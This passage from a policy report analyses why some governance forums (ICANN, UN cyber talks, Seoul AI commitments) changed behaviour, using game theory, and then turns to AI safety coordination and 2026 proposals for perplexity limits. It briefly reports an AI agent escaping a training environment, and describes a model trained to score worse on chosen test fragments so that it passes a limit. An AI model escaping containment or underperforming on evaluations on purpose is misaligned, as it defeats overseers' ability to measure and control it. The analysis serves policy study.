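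Copied wording is strong evidence of uptake, as with the "public core" of the internet. Legislators had a reason to copy, because companies can more easily follow several countries' rules if those rules cover the same products. The influence probably ran both ways, since EU governments belong to the OECD and knew in 2023 that the Act needed a definition. Without the OECD, the EU would still have regulated AI, but perhaps with its list of techniques as the definition. The effect on companies is therefore limited to which products the law covers, though the Act's rules for AI systems do not apply to products outside the definition.

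### Labels for AI-generated media

The Partnership on AI, a non-profit founded by six technology companies in 2016, has more than 120 member organisations, most of them from civil society. In 2023 it published a voluntary framework on synthetic media, meaning images, video and sound that AI has generated or significantly altered. The framework covers consent, harmful uses and telling audiences how content was made. Its supporters, including OpenAI, TikTok, Adobe and the BBC, agreed to write case studies of how they applied it.

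The case studies give unusually concrete accounts of decisions. The BBC described using AI-generated faces to hide the identities of people in a documentary about recovering from alcoholism. Canada's public broadcaster, CBC, explained why it had decided against using AI to disguise a news source. Both organisations could cite the same framework for different choices, so it helped them reason about whether to use AI but did not determine the answer. Participants wrote about their own conduct, and nobody compared them with similar organisations that had not taken part.

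*Regulating Reality* (Leibowicz, 2025) adds interviews with 13 people from participating organisations and 10 officials who had not participated. Including the officials makes the sample less one-sided, although Leibowicz had worked on the framework. The interviews showed the limits of labels. A label that identifies AI does not tell viewers whether a video is misleading, and people can deceive with ordinary editing. Labels also work only if audiences trust whoever applied them.

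Companies have labelled more AI-generated content since 2023, but the partnership's framework is not the only possible cause. Adobe, Microsoft, Twitter and The New York Times began work in 2020 on what became a technical standard for recording where an image came from. Wang and colleagues gave the eight companies that make audio or visual models an average score of 84% for marking AI-generated content, and six of the eight sat on the standard's steering committee. The standard probably did more than the partnership's guidance because engineers could build it into products.

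### Legal duties for developers

Safety frameworks have also gone from pledge to law. California's 2025 law requires large developers to write, publish and comply with one. A company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is still unclear. Companies can rewrite their frameworks at will, but breaking the current version carries a legal risk, which may encourage them to promise less.

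The EU's rules go further. Since August 2025, the AI Act has imposed duties on providers of new general-purpose models, and providers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce severe risks. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order changes, and restrict a model on the EU market or withdraw it. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

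Companies can show that they meet their legal duties in the EU by following a voluntary code of practice. By June 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Mistral had signed it, xAI had signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta had declined, according to the Future of Life Institute. A company that declined to sign at the Seoul summit took on no obligations, whereas Meta must still meet its legal duties in the EU and prove in some other way that it does. Mistral has never published the framework it promised at Seoul, but because it signed the code, it must supply one to the EU's AI Office.

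The Act also has gaps. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The public may never see the frameworks that companies give to officials, and models that companies use only internally may fall outside the rules. The Commission's powers are only four months old, so it is too early to say whether companies have changed their models because of them.

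## Why did some forums change behaviour and others not?

Forums changed behaviour most clearly where participants gained by acting alike, or where somebody could penalise rule-breaking. Where each participant gained by breaking the rule and nobody could penalise it, governments and companies signed texts and mostly carried on as before. Powerful states had a large say in which forums could impose penalties. Corporate influence and gradual persuasion explain some results that these factors don't.

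### The cases side by side

In a coordination problem, everyone gains by matching what the others do. In a cooperation problem, everyone gains if all keep a rule, but each gains more by breaking it while the others keep it. The table sorts the cases by this distinction and by four conditions that might explain the results. The last column gives the furthest step reached in each case, whether or not the forum caused it.

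| Case | Kind of problem | Enforcement point | Monitoring | Decisive actors | Powerful state or law behind it | Furthest step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| African exchange points | Coordination | None needed | Each network sees its own traffic | A few networks per country | African Union and EU money | Effect, mostly through others |
| Community network licences | Advice; little conflict | None over regulators | None | One regulator per country | National telecoms law | Uptake |
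| Internet shutdowns | Government gains at its public's expense | None | Outsiders can detect them | One government at a time | None | Output |
| End of US control of the root zone | Coordination, with a dispute over who is in charge | US contract | US review of the plan | One government | United States | Behaviour |
| ICANN's policy on disputed names | Cooperation | Accreditation | Trademark owners' complaints | All registrars, one by one | United States, WIPO | Behaviour |
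| ICANN's abuse clauses | Cooperation | Accreditation | Complaints, audits, blocklists | All registries and registrars, one by one | Governments' committee, EU law | Behaviour, cause uncertain |
| Public records of name ownership | Conflict between privacy and access | Accreditation, then EU fines | Anyone can look | ICANN and the EU | EU privacy law | Behaviour, because of the law |
| WEF guidelines on buying AI | Advice; little conflict | None | Almost none | Many separate buyers | British government | Behaviour, in a few pilots |
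| CEPI | Coordination: each funder pays if others do | None | Payments are visible | Five founding funders | Germany, Japan, Norway | Behaviour |
| UN cyber norms | Cooperation | None | Weak; attackers hide | A few cyber powers | All major powers endorsed them | Uptake |
| US–China deal on trade secrets | Cooperation | US sanctions | Security companies | Two | United States | Behaviour, for a time |
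| Autonomous weapons talks | Cooperation | None | Very hard | A few military powers | United States and Russia opposed | Uptake of principles |
| UN panel on AI | Shortage of information | None | No power to demand data | A few companies and states | United States opposed | Output |
| Seoul: publish a framework | Cooperation; small gain from cheating | Bad publicity only | Anyone can check | About 20 companies | EU law expected | Behaviour |
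| Seoul: stop if a model is too dangerous | Cooperation; large gain from cheating | None | Companies judge themselves | The same companies | None | Uptake, then retreat |
| Montreal Protocol, for comparison | Cooperation | Trade ban | Production and trade figures | A few producers | Binding treaty | Effect, share disputed |

Among the cooperation problems, behaviour changed wherever somebody could withhold something valuable, and almost nowhere else. The one exception was that companies published most of the safety frameworks they had promised at Seoul.

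The number of decisive actors only partly explains which forums changed behaviour. *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (Oye, 1985) treats the number of players as one of the main conditions for cooperation between states, along with their potential gains and how long they expect to deal with one another. Yet ICANN's contracts work with more than two thousand registrars, while talks on autonomous weapons have stalled even though only a few armies are decisive. ICANN deals with each registrar separately, so none has to wait for the others to act.

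Sixteen cases are too few to separate the effects of conditions that occur together, and nearly every case with a strong enforcement point also had a powerful state or a law behind it. Anyone sorting the cases already knows how they ended, which makes it easy to label a failure a cooperation problem.

### When talk is enough

Suppose two internet providers, A and B, want to exchange traffic and can meet at a data centre in the north of the city or one in the south. Each gets a payoff of 3 if they choose the same building and nothing if they don't. Each cell lists A's payoff first, then B's.

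| | B goes north | B goes south |
|---|---|---|
| A goes north | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| A goes south | 0, 0 | 3, 3 |

Economists call an announcement "cheap talk" when making it has no direct effect on payoffs and binds nobody. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) explains why people can still believe such an announcement. Suppose A says it is going north, B does best by going the same way as A, and A does best by going north if B does. A's announcement is "self-committing" because A gains by carrying it out once B believes it, and "self-signalling" because A wants B to believe it only if it is true.

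Stein (1982), in *Coordination and collaboration*, argues that coordination agreements are self-enforcing because a party that departs from one immediately hurts itself, even if no one responds. For example, a provider that installs its equipment in the wrong building can't exchange traffic.

Talk works less well when the parties want to make the same choice but disagree about which one. If A gets 3 from meeting in the north and 2 from meeting in the south, and B's payoffs are the reverse, each will announce its own favourite. *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry* (Farrell, 1987) showed that even a little conflict of this kind keeps talk from producing complete coordination. The same reasoning applies to companies choosing a technical standard.

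Almost nobody wanted two competing directories of domain names, but governments argued for years about who should control the existing one, the root zone. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argues that parties bargain harder when they expect an agreement to last, because they would have to live with a bad deal for longer. Whoever took over the root zone could expect to keep it for decades, so each side had reason to hold out.

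### When each side gains by cheating

Suppose two registrars promise to turn away customers who look like criminals. If both keep the promise, each earns 4. If only one breaks it, that registrar takes the other's customers and earns 6, while the honest one earns nothing. If both break it, the industry's reputation suffers and each earns 2.

| | B keeps the promise | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the promise | 4, 4 | 0, 6 |
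| A cheats | 6, 0 | 2, 2 |

A earns 2 more by cheating whatever B does, getting 6 instead of 4 if B cooperates and 2 instead of 0 if B cheats. B faces the same choice, so both cheat and earn 2 each instead of 4. This is the prisoner's dilemma. A's promise to cooperate is no longer self-committing, since A would gain by breaking it even if B believed it. It is also not self-signalling, because A wants B to believe it whether or not A plans to keep it.

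Stein calls the solution to a prisoner's dilemma "collaboration" and argues that it needs ways to detect cheating and secure compliance. Snidal (1985), in *Coordination versus Prisoners' Dilemma*, warns against treating every international problem as a prisoner's dilemma. Coordination problems and prisoner's dilemmas call for institutions that differ in how formal, stable and adaptable they are, and in how much they need a dominant state. By that standard, the IGF's lack of sanctions is a weakness in dealing with internet shutdowns but not exchange points.

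Some agreements fall between these two extremes. In the "stag hunt", two hunters each earn 9 if both hunt a stag, and a hunter who goes after the stag alone earns nothing. A hunter who goes after rabbits earns 7 if the other does too and 8 if the other hunts the stag. A hunter should therefore go for the stag only when at least seven-eighths sure that the other will. The game theorist Robert Aumann argued that a promise to hunt the stag is no evidence of intent, because a hunter who plans to hunt rabbits also wants the other to go after the stag. Farrell and Rabin see merit in this argument but suspect that talk would help a good deal. CEPI's founders faced a similar problem, since a vaccine fund was worth joining only if other funders joined too. They announced their money together in public, which gave each of them the assurance it needed.

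### Adding a penalty

A penalty can change the registrars' calculation. A registrar keeps its promise when

chance of detection × penalty > gain from cheating

With a gain of 2 and a penalty of 5, the chance of detection must exceed 2 ÷ 5, or 40%, to deter cheating. At 30%, cheating on an honest rival earns 6 − 1.5 = 4.5 on average, more than the 4 from keeping the promise. At 50%, it earns only 3.5. The gain from cheating is 2 whatever the rival does, so a registrar in this position does not need to trust its rival.

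If the penalty is below 2, even certain detection is not enough to secure compliance. The UN's cyber norms carry no penalty, so better methods of tracing hackers would not make states follow them unless other governments were also ready to respond to violations.

The formula also assumes that the enforcer punishes everyone it catches. If it punishes only half of them, detection has to exceed 80%. The Transnational Institute's *Multistakeholderism: a critical look* (2019), a report on a workshop of 30 researchers, practitioners and activists, describes voluntary bodies that rarely punish anyone. The Kimberley Process, which tries to stop the sale of diamonds that finance wars, can expel a member only by consensus. Campaigners fought for a long time to get the company IOI expelled from the Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil, and had to get the complaints panel separated from the governing board,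 on which IOI sat. Some initiatives admitted they feared that strict enforcement would leave them with no members.

A penalty can also turn a cooperation problem into a coordination problem. Suppose the registrars agree that honest ones will impose the penalty of 5 on cheats and that cheats will punish nobody. Cheating on an honest rival now earns 6 − 5 = 1, less than the 4 from being honest. Cheating on another cheat still earns 2, more than the 0 from being honest. Each registrar therefore does best by doing what the other does. According to *Earth stewardship*, the Montreal Protocol's threat of trade restrictions had this kind of effect on countries outside it. Barrett (2016), in his climate policy slides *The Paris Agreement*, argues that the international system is very bad at enforcement and very good at coordination, so negotiators should look for more agreements of this type.

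### Evidence that fits badly

Laboratory experiments are evidence against the claim that talk fails when people gain by cheating. *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Balliet, 2010) combined 45 results from experiments in which each player gained by holding back but the group gained if everyone contributed. Letting people talk raised cooperation by about one standard deviation, a large effect. *Reward, punishment, and cooperation*, an analysis of 187 results, estimates the effect of punishment at 0.70 standard deviations. Talk can therefore raise cooperation far more than the simple theory predicts, though the two analyses cover different experiments and so don't establish that it works better than punishment.

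Farrell and Rabin's explanation is that people playing for moderate stakes seem to get some satisfaction from cooperating with others who also cooperate, which turns the dilemma into a coordination game. The effect may not carry over to diplomacy, where a minister or chief executive acts for others and the stakes are far higher. Balliet also found a much larger effect for face-to-face discussion (1.21) than for written messages (0.46), and summit declarations are written.

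Barrett also describes an experiment, designed with Astrid Dannenberg, that is more like international negotiation. Players chose a target for a common pot, pledged amounts and then paid in. According to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*, they knew only a range for the amount needed to avoid disaster, and everyone lost heavily if the pot fell short. When players reviewed one another's pledges, they set higher targets and pledged somewhat more, but they did not pay in more. Several voluntary texts in the table followed the same pattern.

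Groups can also create their own penalties. Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, in *Covenants with and without a Sword* (1992), tested agreements to share a common resource and concluded that people can make credible commitments without an outside enforcer. In *Learning from regulatory failure*, a more recent experiment, 96% of groups agreed on how to conserve a shared resource, but only a third also agreed on penalties. The groups with penalties had a median score about 11% higher. Because groups chose whether to have penalties, their higher scores may reflect better organisation rather than the penalties themselves.

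The penalty rule can explain the Seoul frameworks even though no law then required them. A framework cost a large company little to write, and anyone could see whether it existed on the due date. Because a missing framework was certain to be noticed, even a small embarrassment could outweigh the gain from breaking the promise. A promise to stop developing a model is far more expensive to keep and much harder for outsiders to check. The rule fits both results, but only as an explanation after the event, because nobody measured the gains or the embarrassment beforehand.

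ICANN's record shows the limits of enforcement power. ICANN can punish registrars for breaking a rule only after its participants agree on one, and for more than a decade they could not agree on what to do about domain ownership records. It also cannot punish the criminals behind phishing, because they have no contract with ICANN.

### Power

A simpler explanation is that forums ratify what strong states already want. The United States kept the root zone out of UN control and got a promise from China by threatening sanctions. With Russia, it blocked binding rules on autonomous weapons. The workshop report describes the founding of ICANN as a deliberate American strategy to put private companies, rather than governments, in charge of the internet's names, and the policy papers of the 1990s give a similar account.

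Scholte gives a broader version of this explanation, in which multistakeholder bodies for the internet grew out of support from leading states, a network of well-connected people who moved between institutions, companies' search for profit, and ideas that made the approach seem natural. This could explain why such bodies exist, but it is less helpful in explaining why ICANN changed what registrars do and the IGF did not change what governments do about shutdowns, since both bodies had the backing of leading states.

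The 2015 cyber norms help separate the effect of powerful states' support from the effect of enforcement. The United States, Russia and China all endorsed the norms, which carried no penalties, and the known attacks continued. Support from powerful states was therefore not enough to change behaviour. A defender of the power explanation can reply that these states endorsed the norms because the norms required so little, which is the argument Downs and colleagues make about shallow treaties.

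Power probably matters most early, when somebody decides whether a forum will have a way to enforce its decisions. Registrars obey ICANN because the US government let a private body control something they could not do without. European law had a similar effect on domain ownership records, although American officials wanted them open. Weaker participants still affected the details. For example, ICANN's working groups wrote the rules for removing its board.

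### Corporate capture

Harris Gleckman, who wrote a book on multistakeholder governance and democracy and helped convene the Transnational Institute's workshop, sees multistakeholder forums as rivals to government by states. There is no agreed way to decide who counts as a stakeholder, so the convener decides. According to the workshop report, companies then use their greater money and expertise to slow reform, and often send public relations staff instead of people who could change how the company works. The Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil had about 4,000 members, including 53 environmental or social campaign groups, which elected two of its 16 governors.

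Parts of the record fit this account. At ICANN, registries and registrars hold enough votes to block a policy, and the board rejected most of the security recommendations it received in 2021. AI companies wrote their own safety frameworks and later loosened them. According to the workshop report, BP belonged to the transparency initiative for oil and mining while lobbying against binding rules for the industry.

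But capture can't explain the failures of talks in which companies had no vote. Governments alone negotiated the cyber norms and the texts on autonomous weapons, and those talks restrained conduct less than ICANN's contracts did. A single corporate interest can't explain ICANN's policy on disputed names either, because trademark owners gained from it at the expense of registrars' customers. ICANN has no power over search engines or social networks, so the workshop report goes too far in blaming its model for private monopolies, abuse of personal data and fake news.

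The workshop's participants were mostly critics and did not test their account against a comparison group. They observed that companies sometimes join because campaigners have exposed them as the worst offenders, which is the reverse of the usual selection effect. Scholte found very few studies of how funders influence multistakeholder bodies, although such studies would best show whether money buys decisions.

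### Persuasion over time

Penalties matter less if governments come to want different things. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) describes how this can happen in three stages. Campaigners first persuade some governments to adopt a new standard of conduct, often working through an existing organisation. Once enough states have adopted it, usually about a third, others follow because of international pressure, even without much demand at home. Finally, people take the standard for granted and stop debating it.

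"International Norm Dynamics and Political Change" uses the campaign against landmines as its example of a tipping point. About 60 states supported a ban by May 1997, and more than 120 signed the treaty that December. Neither the IGF nor the UN's cyber talks has produced a result on that scale, but the idea of protecting the internet's public core spread in a similar way, from a scholar's proposal in 2015 to a UN text in 2021.

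Persuasion is a weaker explanation for what has happened with autonomous weapons. About half the world's states support a binding instrument, well beyond the tipping point, but the main military powers have not followed. Finnemore and Sikkink allow for this by arguing that some states matter more than others to a norm's success. But if those states also have the most to lose from the norm, the theory adds little to the prisoner's dilemma in the hardest cases. Norms can also weaken. In 2025, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland moved to leave the landmine treaty because they feared a Russian attack.

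The theory is also hard to test. If the only evidence that governments have accepted a norm is that they follow it, their acceptance cannot also explain why they follow it. Better evidence would be a government that followed the norm when breaking it would have served its interests. There is not yet a clear example of this with the UN's cyber norms.

### The case for forums that only talk

The best defence of these forums begins with their use for sharing information. Farrell and Rabin imagine a worker telling an employer how able she is. The employer can believe her if she wants the job that suits her ability, because she has no reason to lie, but not if she wants the better-paid job whatever her ability. Likewise, a village network has no reason to lie when it tells a regulator which rule is blocking it. A company has a reason to tell officials its product is safe whether or not it is,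 so officials need tests of their own.

Useful information can take years to have an effect. An official might hear about a problem at a meeting, change jobs, and draft a rule five years later without recording where the idea came from. Some of the most valuable effects would be invisible. If two governments use the UN's directory of cyber contacts to clear up a misunderstanding, there is no retaliation and no news story. Hofmann reports that some scholars suggest the IGF makes it normal for companies and campaigners to take part in intergovernmental talks, which would also be hard to see in any single decision.

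All of this is plausible, but people could defend almost any meeting in the same way, so the defence needs evidence. Several kinds are within reach:

- National internet governance forums began in different years. Researchers could check whether countries changed their licensing rules sooner after starting one than similar countries without one.
- Governments could keep a dated log of calls made through the cyber directory, with a note of what each side had been planning, and publish it after some years.
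- Interviewers could ask the officials who wrote a rule where they got the idea, without mentioning the forum, and include officials who never attended.
- Archives could show whether a government dropped a plan after a meeting and what reason its staff gave at the time.

The defence would be much weaker if the rules changed no sooner in countries with forums than in those without, or if nobody used the directory in a serious incident. Researchers would also have to look for harm, because forums can spread bad ideas or mislead governments about one another's intentions.

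### What talk costs

Meetings take up time that small organisations find hardest to spare. Hofmann, citing Milton Mueller, writes that IGF participants have spent "countless hours" keeping their groups together and negotiating the boundaries between them. All the international campaign groups have left the Kimberley Process, and the workshop report attributes such departures to slow progress or to a lack of money and staff to keep up. The companies and large charities that can stay then have more influence over the result.

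Delay does more damage when the harm continues in the meantime. Keohane (2016) writes that the UN climate process has produced plenty of "climate talk" and little "climate action". Barrett put the total effect of 25 years of climate negotiations at "very close to zero", according to State of the Planet, Columbia University's climate news site. That is probably too harsh, since Britain changed its climate target after a report by the UN's climate panel. But Barrett's main complaint is that negotiators could have done other things instead, such as agreeing on technical standards for particular industries.

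Critics also fear that voluntary forums take the place of laws, because governments can point to a forum when voters demand action and companies can point to their membership. The history in the workshop report only partly supports this. The UN tried to write a code of conduct for multinational companies in the 1970s, but the attempt failed before most of the voluntary initiatives existed, so they may have filled a gap that governments had already left. Defenders add that voluntary texts can prepare the way for binding ones, as the OECD's definition of AI did for the EU's law and safety frameworks did for California's.

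An end date can limit the harm from delay, as it did for the Seoul frameworks and some of the UN's cyber groups. In 2025 governments made the IGF and the cyber talks permanent, so neither now has to produce a result to continue.

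## What does this record imply for AI safety coordination?

Coordinating on AI safety involves at least five tasks, and the record suggests a different kind of forum for each. Expert panels and technical groups can help where most parties gain by agreeing, such as on evidence and test methods. Minimum safeguards and limits on the pace of development need a body that can penalise cheating, and no international body can yet penalise an AI company.

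### Five tasks

| Task | Kind of problem | Who has a record with such problems |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing on the evidence | Shortage of information, with some reason to hide it | Expert panels, such as the ozone assessments |
| Shared test methods | Coordination, with disputes over whose method to use | Technical standards bodies |
| Incident reporting | Cooperation; modest gain from cheating | Regulators and treaties that create a duty to report |
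| Minimum safeguards | Cooperation; larger gain from cheating | ICANN, through contracts; the ozone treaty, through trade limits |
| Limits on the pace of development | Cooperation; very large gain from cheating | Arms control treaties between a few states, with inspections |

Companies hold most of the evidence. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the outside group METR, examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR had unusually close access and published its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. A UN panel that works from published research sees even less of the evidence.

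Test methods are easier to agree on, because every developer saves effort if others measure the same thing in the same way. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry association, describes one test for biological weapons. Novices simulate the main steps of an attack with and without the model, and evaluators measure how much the model raises their success rate. Companies may still argue for whichever version makes their own models look safest. An agreed method can also still be poor. Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, has warned that tests of dangerous abilities are not on track for the role that safety policies give them.

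Everyone wants to read other people's incident reports and has some reason to hold back their own. After the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, the Soviet Union said nothing for two days, until Swedish monitors picked up the radiation. Within five months, governments had adopted a convention requiring early notice of nuclear accidents that could affect other countries. Hiding such an accident gains a government little, since its neighbours can detect it. An AI agent that breaks out of a test may leave no trace outside the company, so AI incident reporting depends more on legal duties, like those in the EU and California, and on protecting people who report. American aviation has protected them since 1976, when NASA began collecting confidential reports from pilots. The regulator generally doesn't penalise a pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation.

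The promise to stop was the part of the Seoul commitments that companies weakened, because a company that skips safeguards saves money and time, and one that ignores a limit on pace may overtake its rivals. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) uses trade talks to show how much harder agreement gets as more parties join. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to cut tariffs by 26%. In the round that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to cut them by 38%. Only a few companies and governments are decisive in advanced AI, which should make agreement easier. But the paper also notes that central bodies for new technologies are hard to create when a few states have far more at stake than the rest, as in AI.

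### Three popular analogies

People who want an "ICANN for AI" usually mean a body outside government whose rules companies must follow. The idea appears to have no official sponsor. ICANN works because registrars can't do business without the root zone, which the US government controlled from the start and handed over on its own conditions. AI has no equivalent, because developers can train and run models without being listed in a shared directory, and users gain nothing from everyone relying on one list of approved models. An AI body would first need something else to withhold, and governments or a few large companies control the likely candidates.

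Canada and France proposed an AI panel modeled on the climate panel in 2018. The G7 rejected the plan in 2019, according to Cihon and colleagues, and negotiations moved to the OECD, where a looser partnership of governments and experts began in 2020. The technology executives Mustafa Suleyman and Eric Schmidt revived the comparison with the climate panel in 2023, and the UN's Scientific Panel now does much of what an AI version would do. Governments approve the climate panel's summaries, and it also had decades of public measurements to draw on, whereas much of the evidence on AI stays inside companies, as METR's redacted assessment illustrates. Even an exact copy of the climate panel would help mainly with the first task in the table.

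OpenAI's founders made the best-known case for an AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency. In May 2023 Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever suggested that projects above some level of capability or computing power would eventually need an international inspector. The Decoder quotes their warning against applying similar standards to technology "far below this bar". António Guterres spoke favourably of such an agency the next month. The Decoder also reports a 2026 proposal by Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, for an international organisation that could help slow the most advanced development when needed.

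The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957. Its inspectors check that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. Three conditions make this feasible. A bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make and can be weighed. Most states gave up nuclear weapons by treaty and received help with civilian nuclear power in return. The agency can report a violator to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions. It has still failed at times. Inspectors missed Iraq's secret programme before the 1991 Gulf War, and North Korea expelled them in 2002 and tested a bomb four years later.

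Advanced chips are the closest thing in AI to enriched uranium, since few companies can make them and large numbers are hard to hide. But chips have many ordinary uses, and a finished model is a file that anyone with access can copy. The IAEA mostly inspects countries that have agreed not to build bombs and does not police the arsenals of the United States, Russia or China, whereas AI inspections would mainly cover the United States and China. Treaties such as START, in which two rivals inspected each other's missiles, are therefore a better model than the IAEA for limits on the pace of AI development.

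### Possible enforcement points

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the numbers that make it work, so others can download, change and run it. Such models weaken every enforcement point below, because the developer can't recall the copies.

| Enforcement point | Who controls it | How open-weight models limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | The US government, through export rules; chip designers such as Nvidia; the manufacturer TSMC in Taiwan; the Dutch machine maker ASML | Running a published model takes far fewer chips than training one |
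| Cloud computing | Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other providers, and the governments that regulate them | Users can move to their own machines or another provider |
| Market access | The EU, the US Commerce Department, China's regulators | An order can stop a company selling a model, but copies stay in use |
| Public procurement | Each government as a customer | An agency can run a free model without signing a contract with its maker |
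| Liability | Legislatures and courts, with insurers setting prices | A victim may find no developer within reach of a court |

Controlling chips is the strongest candidate for limiting the pace of AI development. Since 2022, the United States has used export rules to restrict China's access to the best chips, though it has loosened and tightened the rules several times. These rules could also support an agreement if they let countries that accept inspections buy chips more freely. So far, Washington has mostly used them to keep ahead of China, which gives China little reason to trust an American-run system.

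Rules based on computing power also miss some progress. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warns that laws on advanced AI assume that capability comes mainly from larger pretraining, the first stage of training, when a model learns from huge amounts of text. Companies have since made large gains by letting models reason for longer when they answer. A regulator that counts only the computing power used in pretraining would miss those gains.

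Restricting market access is better suited to minimum safeguards. The EU can already fine a developer or restrict its model, and the Commerce Department's 2026 order suspending Anthropic's Fable 5 showed how quickly a government can act against a company within its reach. Both powers are national or regional, so a developer could in principle leave the EU market, and a model banned in one place may remain available elsewhere. Procurement is weaker because it affects only companies that want the government's business and because, as the British record shows, buyers often lack the staff to enforce their conditions.

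Liability applies only after harm occurs, which is too late for a disaster that no company could pay for. It can still encourage companies to prevent smaller harms. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to apply a new product liability law that treats software as a product, so people hurt by defective software can claim compensation without proving negligence. The law exempts open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. This protects volunteers, but it also means the maker of a free model may owe nothing when someone else misuses it.

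### The 2026 proposals to limit capability

AI companies began calling for limits on their own industry in mid-2026. In July, Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that employees had asked Washington to help plan a slowdown. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), Pachocki warned that no lab had solved alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, then argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that work on the risks could keep up. In November, he followed up with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which sets out principles for legislation and steps Anthropic had taken on its own.

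Pachocki proposed a measure on which to base common limits, as Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported on 23 November. The measure is perplexity, which scores how well a model predicts text it has not seen. If the model gives probability pᵢ to the word or fragment that actually comes next, and the test contains N fragments, then

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N

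Perplexity is e raised to the average negative natural log of the probability a model gives the right fragment. A model that always gives the right fragment a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. Lower scores are better. Under Pachocki's proposal, companies would commit not to go below an agreed score until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a specific milestone.

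OpenAI published its own scores in support. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that log-perplexity had been falling by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since, roughly seven times as fast. OpenAI measured 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code, so other companies can't run the same test. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Pachocki acknowledging that the figures help competitors see where OpenAI stands. Publishing them put OpenAI at a disadvantage, which makes it better evidence of intent than a statement of principle.

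On 30 November, Altman and Brockman turned the idea into two principles in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Limits on how far AI may exceed human ability would change over time, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. But they did not choose a first limit, an inspector or a penalty, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The education researcher Stephen Downes (2026), in a short comment also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

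That judgement is harsh, since OpenAI had already held back some of its own work. The Rundown AI reports that in late August OpenAI said it had paused some training and put its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from rewards, on hold. Constantin reports another pause in September, after an agent escaped a training environment. OpenAI said that pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Both pauses followed embarrassing incidents, so they show that a company can stop for a while after something goes wrong, but they are weaker evidence that it would stop at a number agreed in advance while a rival carried on.

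Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own scores and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that perplexity would make a poor limit by itself, mainly because it ignores reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points to two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining score but scored 127 and 149 on a broader measure of capability. A limit on perplexity would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan and Lorica both note has alignment problems of its own.

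A company could also cheat on a perplexity limit by making its model score worse than it otherwise would. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a very capable model that never produces the letter Z. It gives every fragment containing a Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite. A subtler version would be harder to catch. Suppose the limit is a log-perplexity of 1.0 and a company's model scores 0.95, which is too good to pass. The company trains it to be bad at 1% of the fragments in the test, so that each of those scores 10. The average becomes 0.99 × 0.95 + 0.01 × 10 = 1.04, and the model passes with almost no loss of useful ability. Auditors would have to read the training data and methods, and perhaps retrain the model briefly to see what it could do.

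Larsen and colleagues also worry about an "overhang". If companies keep discovering better methods while the limit holds, they can use all of them at once when it is lifted or someone breaks it, and a thief could use them sooner. They still support the proposal because the delay is valuable and a first standard can be improved. They think a neutral third party could fairly easily build a shared test. Their case is persuasive as long as the limit is a first step. The overhang and the gap over reinforcement learning would both get worse with time, so a perplexity limit left unchanged for years could measure very little.

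### What a breach would cost

| Proposal | What is promised | Who could check | Cost of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's limits | Common limits, with safeguards shown before each is passed | Nobody named | None stated |
| Kaplan's reply | Anthropic's scores, and an offer to work together | Outsiders can't yet reproduce the scores | None; it is an offer |
| Anthropic's outside evaluators | Access for several organisations to internal systems and data | The evaluators | Bad publicity, if they can speak freely |
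| US–China dialogue and incident channel | Talks, and a way to pass on news of AI incidents | Each government sees whether the other responds | Lost trust |
| US–China "guardrails" | No published details | Nobody, without a text | None |

Anthropic's plan for outside evaluators comes closest to answering who could check. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the company publish how much of its research AI carries out, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. Evaluators from several organisations would get access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. Any similar arrangement needs at least the right METR kept when Anthropic made redactions, which was to disclose that something had been removed and whether the removal affected the findings.

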